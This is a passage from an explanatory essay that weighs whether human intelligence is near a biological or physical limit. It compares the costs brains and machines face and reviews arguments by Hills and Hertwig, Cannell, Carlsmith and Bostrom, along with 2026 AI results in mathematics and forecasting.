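The person should switch when another second on the task would bring less than the average gain per second. In Hills and Hertwig's example, F(t) = 1 − e^(−0.6t) and T is 5 seconds, so the best time to switch is after about 2.9 seconds. Someone who stayed twice as long would gain about 14 percent less per second.

A drug that makes people persist longer could therefore help those who switch too soon and hinder those who already switch at the right time. Some experiments fit this prediction. In one that Hills and Hertwig cite, the stimulant modafinil improved performance only in people with lower IQs. In another, amphetamines helped people who were poor at a word-association task but made the best performers worse.

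But this curve has a peak because only the length of concentration varies. If the person could switch tasks in 2.5 seconds instead of 5, the best time to switch would be after about 2.2 seconds, and the gain per second would be 49 percent higher. A particular mind can have a best amount of persistence even if there is no limit on how good a mind could be.

Hills and Hertwig also argue that improving one ability can damage another. The Russian psychologist Alexander Luria studied Shereshevskii, whose memory seemed to have no limits but who had trouble recognising faces because he noticed every change of expression. Hills and Hertwig suggest that a memory which keeps everything makes it harder to pick out what matters. If two abilities compete for the same resources and each has diminishing returns, then improving one beyond the best compromise does more harm to the other than the improvement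 is worth.

However, one man's memory is weak evidence for a general rule that gains in one mental ability weaken others. The rule also assumes that abilities compete for a fixed supply of some resource, but a larger brain could increase that supply. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, which would be surprising if the rule usually held.

Another of their examples is even less secure. They cite a 2006 hypothesis that selection for intelligence made certain genetic diseases more common among Ashkenazi Jews. Bostrom and Sandberg mentioned this hypothesis in 2008 and called the evidence circumstantial, but left the hypothesis out of the 2021 version of their chapter. The diseases could instead have become common by chance in a small founding population.

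Hills and Hertwig wrote that trade-offs do not mean the mind can't be improved, but press accounts presented their argument as showing a limit on intelligence. According to *Why Aren’t We Smarter Already?*, the Association for Psychological Science's press release about their paper, there are "limits on how smart humans can get". The release compares intelligence with height, saying that most hearts couldn't pump blood to the top of an eight-foot body. But Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, grew to eight feet eleven inches. He died at 22, so his height was extremely harmful, but it was possible. The headline of io9's *Why our minds have probably evolved as far as they can go* also goes further than its text, which claims that being much smarter would involve major trade-offs and would be disadvantageous "from an evolutionary perspective".

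Hills and Hertwig make a good case for caution about particular enhancements. They recommend that researchers test each one on people of different abilities and look widely for side effects, because an average improvement could hide harm to some people or to other abilities. Bostrom and Sandberg urge similar caution about drugs that keep people awake. Sleep saves energy, which matters less now that food is plentiful, but it also has poorly understood functions, so a drug that reduces it could cause unexpected harm. The case for caution is stronger still for genetic changes to brain growth, because a patient can stop taking a drug but can't repeat their brain's development.

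## Does a limit on brains carry over to machines?

Some drawbacks of a large brain, such as the demands it places on the mother and the extra food it requires, don't apply to computers. Others apply in a different form, because computers also use energy, give off heat and take time to move information.

| Cost | In a brain | In a machine | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth | The head has to fit through the pelvis | No counterpart | Vanishes |
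| Food | About 20 watts, from food that somebody has to find | Electricity, in whatever amount the owner will pay for | Changes: far more power is available |
| Long childhood | Each person grows and learns from scratch | One long training run, whose results engineers can copy | Changes: learning remains, but copies share it |
| Axon speed | Often about 10 metres a second, a few hundred at most | Up to the speed of light | Changes: at least a million times faster |
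| Channel noise | Ion channels open by chance | No ion channels, but heat can still flip a switch | The limit on axon width vanishes, but some noise remains |
| Heat | Blood carries it away | Air or liquid carries it away | Remains |
| Wiring volume | White matter takes a growing share of larger brains | Wires compete for space on chips and between them | Remains |
| Communication delay | About 10 milliseconds across the brain | Under a nanosecond across the same distance | Shrinks, but still matters because the parts are faster too |

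Cochrane and colleagues note that a larger brain would need more protection from knocks and sudden stops. Like the constraints of birth, this burden doesn't apply to a computer in a rack.

### Energy, training and noise

The brain's power use of 20 watts reflects how much food our ancestors could gather, whereas the owner of a machine can buy more power. Cannell (2022) estimated in *Brain Efficiency* that each copy of a brain-sized artificial network would use about a kilowatt on the chips of the time, which would cost about $2,000 a year including cooling. An animal whose brain used a kilowatt would have to eat more than 20,000 kilocalories a day.

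Kim and Kim (2026), in *Brain-inspired strategies for efficient artificial intelligence*, point out that engineers can also make a machine bigger by adding servers, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. The table describes a machine in a building. A robot that works without a network connection has to carry its computer and battery, so it faces some of the same problems as an animal.

A machine still has to learn, and it may need more experience than a child does. By Cannell's rough count, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from about 100 billion words, ten times as many as a person encounters in a long life. But engineers can copy what it learned to as many machines as they like, whereas a mathematician's children have to learn mathematics from the beginning.

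Noise doesn't disappear along with ion channels, because heat jostles every material. The chance that heat flips a switch by accident is roughly

e^(−E/kT)

where E is the energy it takes to flip the switch and kT, which also appears in Landauer's formula, measures the strength of the jostling. For a single electron at the brain's 70 millivolts, E is about 2.7 times kT, and the chance is about 7 percent. At 1 volt, which is typical of computer chips, E is about 39 times kT, and the chance is about 1 in 10¹⁷. Fourteen times the energy thus makes errors several million billion times rarer. A machine with plenty of power can buy its way out of most noise.

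### Speed and heat

Cochrane and colleagues wrote that humans may be near the peak of what is achievable with "current cellular carbon technology", but they didn't apply this ceiling to computers. They expected silicon, whose capability was growing exponentially, to become a competitor. They didn't calculate how far silicon could go, but their formulas show how much the limit depends on the components.

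Suppose a hypothetical machine has the same 10¹⁵ memory units as the model of the human brain, the same 10,000 connections per unit and the same 10-centimetre width. Each step takes a nanosecond instead of 2 milliseconds, and signals travel at half the speed of light instead of 10 metres a second. An incoming signal would then reach every unit in about 4.4 nanoseconds, compared with 17.5 milliseconds in the human brain, so the machine would be about 4 million times as fast.

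But it would be hard to cool. Cannell estimates that a computer equivalent to the brain would use power in proportion to its speed, and would need about 10 megawatts at a billion steps a second. To remove that much heat, engineers would have to push about 240 litres of water a second through a ball 10 centimetres wide, even if the water warmed by 10 degrees on the way.

They could instead spread the parts through a hall 100 metres wide. The total time would rise to about 0.67 microseconds, nearly all of it spent moving signals between parts. The machine would be 150 times slower than the compact version but still 26,000 times faster than a brain. This estimate leaves out the extra energy needed to send signals further, which could be large. Even so, heat and delay seem to become serious obstacles only at speeds far above the brain's.

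A computer's delays look worse if we count them in steps instead of seconds. Cannell points out that the fastest nerve signals travel about 10 centimetres in a millisecond, which is roughly how long a nerve pulse lasts, and that signals in a computer also travel about 10 centimetres in one tick of its clock. A signal therefore takes about as many steps to cross a computer as wide as a brain as it does to cross a brain, though each of the computer's steps is about a million times shorter.

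### Moving information

Werbos and Wack argue that AI has "the same cost structure" as the brain, although the mechanisms differ. In mammals, white matter grows faster than the grey matter it connects. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, compare every word or piece of a word in a text with every other, so a text twice as long takes four times as many comparisons. In both cases, communication grows faster than what it connects, and Werbos and Wack expect this to eventually limit further growth.

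The likeness is loose because the brain's problem gets worse as the brain grows, while the number of comparisons in a transformer depends on the length of the text. A larger network that reads the same text doesn't have more words to compare. Engineers have also built networks that compare each word with only some of the others. Werbos and Wack liken this to the way larger primate brains keep a smaller share of their long-range connections, which Ardesch and colleagues found in their scans.

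The data traffic between a processor and its memory is a closer parallel to white matter. A synapse stores a connection's strength where the brain uses it, but most computers keep memory and processing apart. By Cannell's figures, a brain-sized network has about 10¹⁵ bits of connection strengths, and moving them 3 centimetres from memory to processor takes 3 kilojoules. Doing this 100 times a second would take 300 kilowatts, or 15,000 times the power a human brain uses.

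Smaller components don't solve the problem. Halving their width lets four times as many fit on a chip, but at best doubles the number of wires leading off it. According to *Making BREAD*, a review of what AI could borrow from biology, brains also pack their wiring into three dimensions, unlike current chips.

Brains therefore still have an advantage over ordinary computers in wiring. Wiring makes AI expensive and will affect how large a machine is worth building. The people who pay for machines have an optimal size, much like the 63 storeys that Clark and Kingston calculated for a skyscraper, and it will change with the price of electricity and the value of the work. But neither wiring nor its price limits machines to human ability.

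### The most efficient brain is not the most capable

Cannell's essay contains the most detailed argument that brains are close to a physical limit. He concludes that the brain is about as efficient as any conventional learning machine could be with 10 watts of power, a radius of 10 centimetres and one lifetime of experience.

Much of the argument depends on what a synapse does. Each pulse that reaches a synapse uses millions of times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing one bit. That would look wasteful if the synapse only erased a bit, but Cannell thinks it does something closer to multiplying two numbers, with about 8 bits of precision in the more precise synapses. A device that multiplies this precisely by adding up small electric charges needs about 100,000 of them, because with fewer, random variation would make the answer too imprecise. At 0.1 electronvolts per charge, this takes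 about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, or some 500,000 times the minimum for erasing one bit.

On this view, most of the energy the brain appears to waste is needed for precision. Yudkowsky, however, had estimated that the brain is about a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit, and *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) argues that Cannell's energy analysis is flawed. The dispute matters to anyone hoping to build a more capable brain that runs on 10 watts.

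It matters much less for the most capable machine that anyone could build, because

operations per second = operations per joule × joules per second

Efficiency is the first factor on the right. Even if brains have already reached maximum efficiency, a machine can still do more by using more energy.

The most efficient brain size can be far from the most capable one. In the invented example where ability is the square root of brain size, a 1.35-litre brain has 0.86 units of ability per litre. A 5.38-litre brain is twice as capable but has only 0.43 units per litre. Ability per litre keeps rising as the brain shrinks, so the most efficient brains in the example are tiny and can do almost nothing.

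A commenter on Cannell's essay compared brains and machines to birds and planes. Birds fly a long way on few calories, but a jet crosses the Atlantic much faster because its owners can burn cheap fuel. Cannell replied that electricity is cheap but not free, and that the world's power supply would limit how much AI could run on the chips of the time. But he accepted that the price of energy would probably not hold back the first human-level systems. By his figures, the world could power billions of copies at a kilowatt each without dramatically increasing how much power it produces.

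Cannell's main concern was how fast AI would improve after it matched people. He argued that if brains are near the limit of efficiency, chips that match them have little room to improve, so better hardware can't produce a sudden leap. Another commenter answered that a leap could come from better programs, more training or simply more chips. Cannell agreed that not knowing the right algorithms was what held AI back at the time.

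Cannell also argues that the brain's methods are hard to beat for speed. People recognise what they see in 100 milliseconds to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps of about 10 milliseconds each. He infers that the brain uses close to the smallest possible number of steps.

Evolution could only find methods that suit slow neurons. A method that needs 1,000 steps in a row would take a brain 10 seconds, too long to be much use for escaping a predator, while a computer could finish almost at once. Cannell replies that machines that do many things in parallel scale far better than machines that do one thing at a time. That is a good reason to build parallel machines, but it doesn't show that long chains of fast steps are useless for every problem.

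Cannell says that artificial minds could copy themselves, share parts, grow larger than a human brain and run far faster, and he does not claim that ability stops at the human level. His analysis also leaves out the methods people use to discover new theories, which may have the most room for improvement.

### How far above us is the limit?

Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) that human abilities such as planning, learning, reasoning and communicating are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit". In his view, they depend on a brain with limited cells, energy, signal speed and rates of input and output, and other systems need not share these limits. For instance, neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer's clock can tick 2 billion times, a comparison he takes from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

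This is a strong case that machines can be faster and larger than brains, but concluding that they can plan or reason much better takes a further step. Carlsmith supports that step with differences in ability among people and among species, and with machines that already match or beat people at particular tasks. The differences among people show that a typical person is below the limit, but not that the most brilliant person is. The machines' performance is better evidence, if the tasks are hard enough.

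Bostrom suggests that humans are probably about the least intelligent species capable of starting a technological civilisation. Evolution raises intelligence slowly, while a civilisation can develop in a few thousand years, so the first species clever enough to start one should do so before it becomes much cleverer. The 10,000 years since farming began are too short for most new mutations to spread, so we would still have roughly the brains we started with.

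The argument is a useful answer to anyone who assumes that humans must be near the upper limit of intelligence because nothing on Earth is smarter. But it has two gaps. People with brains about as large as ours lived for perhaps 200,000 years or more before anyone farmed, so our ancestors may have passed the level of intelligence needed for a civilisation long before they built one. And even if we are just above that minimum, we could still be just below the maximum for a brain, because the argument doesn't show how far apart the two are.

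Cannell made a similar objection when a commenter put Bostrom's idea to him. He said that finding the limits of biology requires working out the physical limits and measuring how close brains come to them. He also thinks language set humans apart by letting knowledge outlive the people who discovered it. If so, civilisation needed a particular new ability, and we can infer little from the arrival of civilisation about where general intelligence stood on any scale.

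### What AI proved in 2026

These arguments used to have little direct evidence. Calculators have been better than people at arithmetic for decades, but someone defending the ceiling could reply that difficult, open-ended reasoning was different. Then, in 2026, AI systems solved research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

In October OpenAI released an AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A computer checked the proof, and in November a committee of five outside experts accepted it, as Dan Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). The proof solves half of a Millennium Prize problem, one of a list of open questions in mathematics. The other half, called the mass gap, was still open in late November.

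The same autumn brought an answer to an old question about the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. The standard fast method dates from 1965 and takes about n log n steps for a list of n numbers. Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) how OpenAI published an AI-generated method that takes very slightly fewer. In late November OpenAI went further and proved that, for the standard kind of circuit that only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants, the right figure is about

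n × √(log n)

For a million numbers, the step count drops from about 20 million to about 4.5 million. Both figures leave out constant factors, which could cancel the gain in practice. Andreas Maier's *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims...* (2026) covers the result, which has a computer-checked proof.

These results would be very surprising if no thinking system could surpass the best human mathematicians, so they are strong evidence against such a limit, at least in mathematics. They are much stronger evidence than a record at chess or arithmetic, because nobody could have written down in advance the steps that would lead to the answers.

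However, the results don't show that people could never have found the same proofs. The Yang–Mills proof rests on earlier human work. The committee's report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), says that this work had not received proper credit. In November, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's AI model, Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof extends to a more general version. On the same day, people working without AI announced their own proof of the general version, according to *The Wire* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026).

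It is also unclear how much of the machines' success came from better ideas and how much from trying more of them. A system that works at the level of a good mathematician but runs in thousands of copies without getting tired could solve problems that no individual has solved. It would achieve more in a year than any person could, though its individual ideas might be no deeper.

Mathematics also suits machines unusually well, because a computer can check whether a proof is right. An AI system can try many approaches, discard the failures and learn from the successes without waiting for real-world results. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence of ability at tasks such as running a country, where nobody can test a thousand policies and keep the best.

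The Fourier result shows that people had missed the best method for 60 years, but it also proves that no method of that kind can take substantially fewer steps than the new one. Even a mind far more intelligent than the one that found the proof could improve only the constant factors.

### Limits outside the mind

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that many important limits lie in the world rather than in the brain. They think people already do some tasks nearly as well as anyone could, because the outcome depends on chance or on facts that nobody can observe. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They also think the fair comparison is between AI and people who use it, not people working without it.

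Unpredictability can hide a large difference in ability. Forecasters often score a prediction by squaring its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If an event has a 70 percent chance of happening and nobody could know more than that, a perfect forecaster says 0.7 and scores 0.21 on average. An ordinary forecaster who says 0.6 scores 0.22 on average, so the perfect forecaster is only 0.01 better, however intelligent it is.

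But nobody knows how much of the uncertainty about a real event is unavoidable. Suppose a better reasoner could work out from the same public information that the chance was really 95 percent. Its average score would be about 0.05, while the person who said 0.6 would average 0.17. The apparent limit of 0.21 would then have been due to human reasoning rather than unavoidable uncertainty.

Forecasting contests between people and AI offer a partial test. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 93 percent of the time, so the result is effectively a tie. The professionals had led by about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

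This near tie fits two explanations. AI may be passing through the human level as it improves, in which case it should be well ahead in later contests. Or people and machines may both be close to the limit of what anyone can predict, in which case the gap should stay near zero. The latest change, from 1.25 points to 0.26, is too small to help distinguish them.

The individual results favour people slightly more. Four of the ten professionals beat every AI system, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. A team of all 274 AI systems did much worse than a team of the ten best, trailing the professionals by about 12 points.

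AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. On 20 August an AI system was leading, people were second and third, and AI systems were fourth and fifth, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). When the contest ended in September, AI systems held the top two places. No AI had won the Cup before, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, but now thinks they are close.

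The top of a leaderboard also depends on luck, as the changes in the last weeks of the Cup suggest. A contest between teams measures typical skill better, because good and bad luck partly cancel out.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that their predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already failed or soon will. That looks premature for forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, and although AI has won an open contest, it has only matched the professionals. The results do count against the idea that machines would remain far behind people at judging messy human affairs. If forecasting ability has a limit, machines can get roughly as close to it as people can.

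### Who can answer which part?

Neuroscientists can measure the brain's parts and how they behave, so they have the best evidence on how thin an axon can be, how wiring grows with brain size and what the primate brain plan might allow. They have less authority on ability than on anatomy, which is why Werbos and Wack decline to rank species by cognition. They note that IQ scores rose by about 30 points in the twentieth century, although human brains did not change biologically. Measurements of neurons also provide little evidence about what a machine without neurons could do.

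Evolutionary biologists can study whether a larger brain would have left its owner with more descendants, which is one kind of value. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, distinguishes the survival value of intelligence, its contribution to how long a species lasts, from its instrumental value, its usefulness for achieving other aims. He argues that biologists have not established the survival value of general intelligence, since horseshoe crabs and their close relatives lack it and have lasted about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*.

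The comparison is uneven because one side is a group of related animals and the other is a single species, but the distinction is useful. Intelligence could be bad for a species in the long run and still be very useful for tasks such as designing bridges. People who build AI choose systems largely for their usefulness, so even a perfect account of why brains stopped growing would not tell us what level of intelligence they will stop at.

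Physicists can say what no machine will do. Computer scientists can say which problems no program can solve and, less often, the minimum number of steps needed to solve a problem. The physicist Matthew Fox combines the two kinds of limit in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024). He warns that predictions of the form "no machine will ever do X" have often been wrong, such as the prediction that no machine would beat a top Go player. He makes two exceptions: no machine will break the laws of physics, and none will compute what a Turing machine cannot. A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer that can run any program, given enough time and memory.

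Fox thinks these amount to the same limit, because a Turing machine could simulate every known physical process, however slowly. The limit applies to people too. With unlimited time, paper and patience, a person could also carry out any program by hand. In that very abstract sense, people and the best possible machines can compute the same things. They differ in speed, memory and how often they make mistakes, and in practice those differences can decide whether anyone ever solves a problem.

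Computer scientists can also test existing machines, which is how we know about the proofs and the forecasts. But these tests show only what machines can do so far. No discipline can yet calculate how much better a mind would become at science or planning with a thousand times the computation.

A forecast about AI can go wrong if it uses evidence from evolutionary biology to answer a question about physics. Selection on primates never limited what silicon can do, so the evidence for a fitness optimum could be entirely correct without showing that nothing can think better than people. Someone who drew that conclusion in 2020 would have given almost no chance to an AI proof about Yang–Mills theory and seen little reason to prepare for machines more capable than their makers.

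It is equally wrong to conclude that ability can rise without limit just because the human ceiling does not hold for machines. AI beat the 1965 Fourier method in October, but by the end of November the same company had ruled out ever larger savings by proving the minimum number of steps the standard circuits need. Forecasting might have a similar limit. AI closed a gap of about 20 points with the professionals in just over a year, but it can pull 20 points ahead only if the future is predictable enough.
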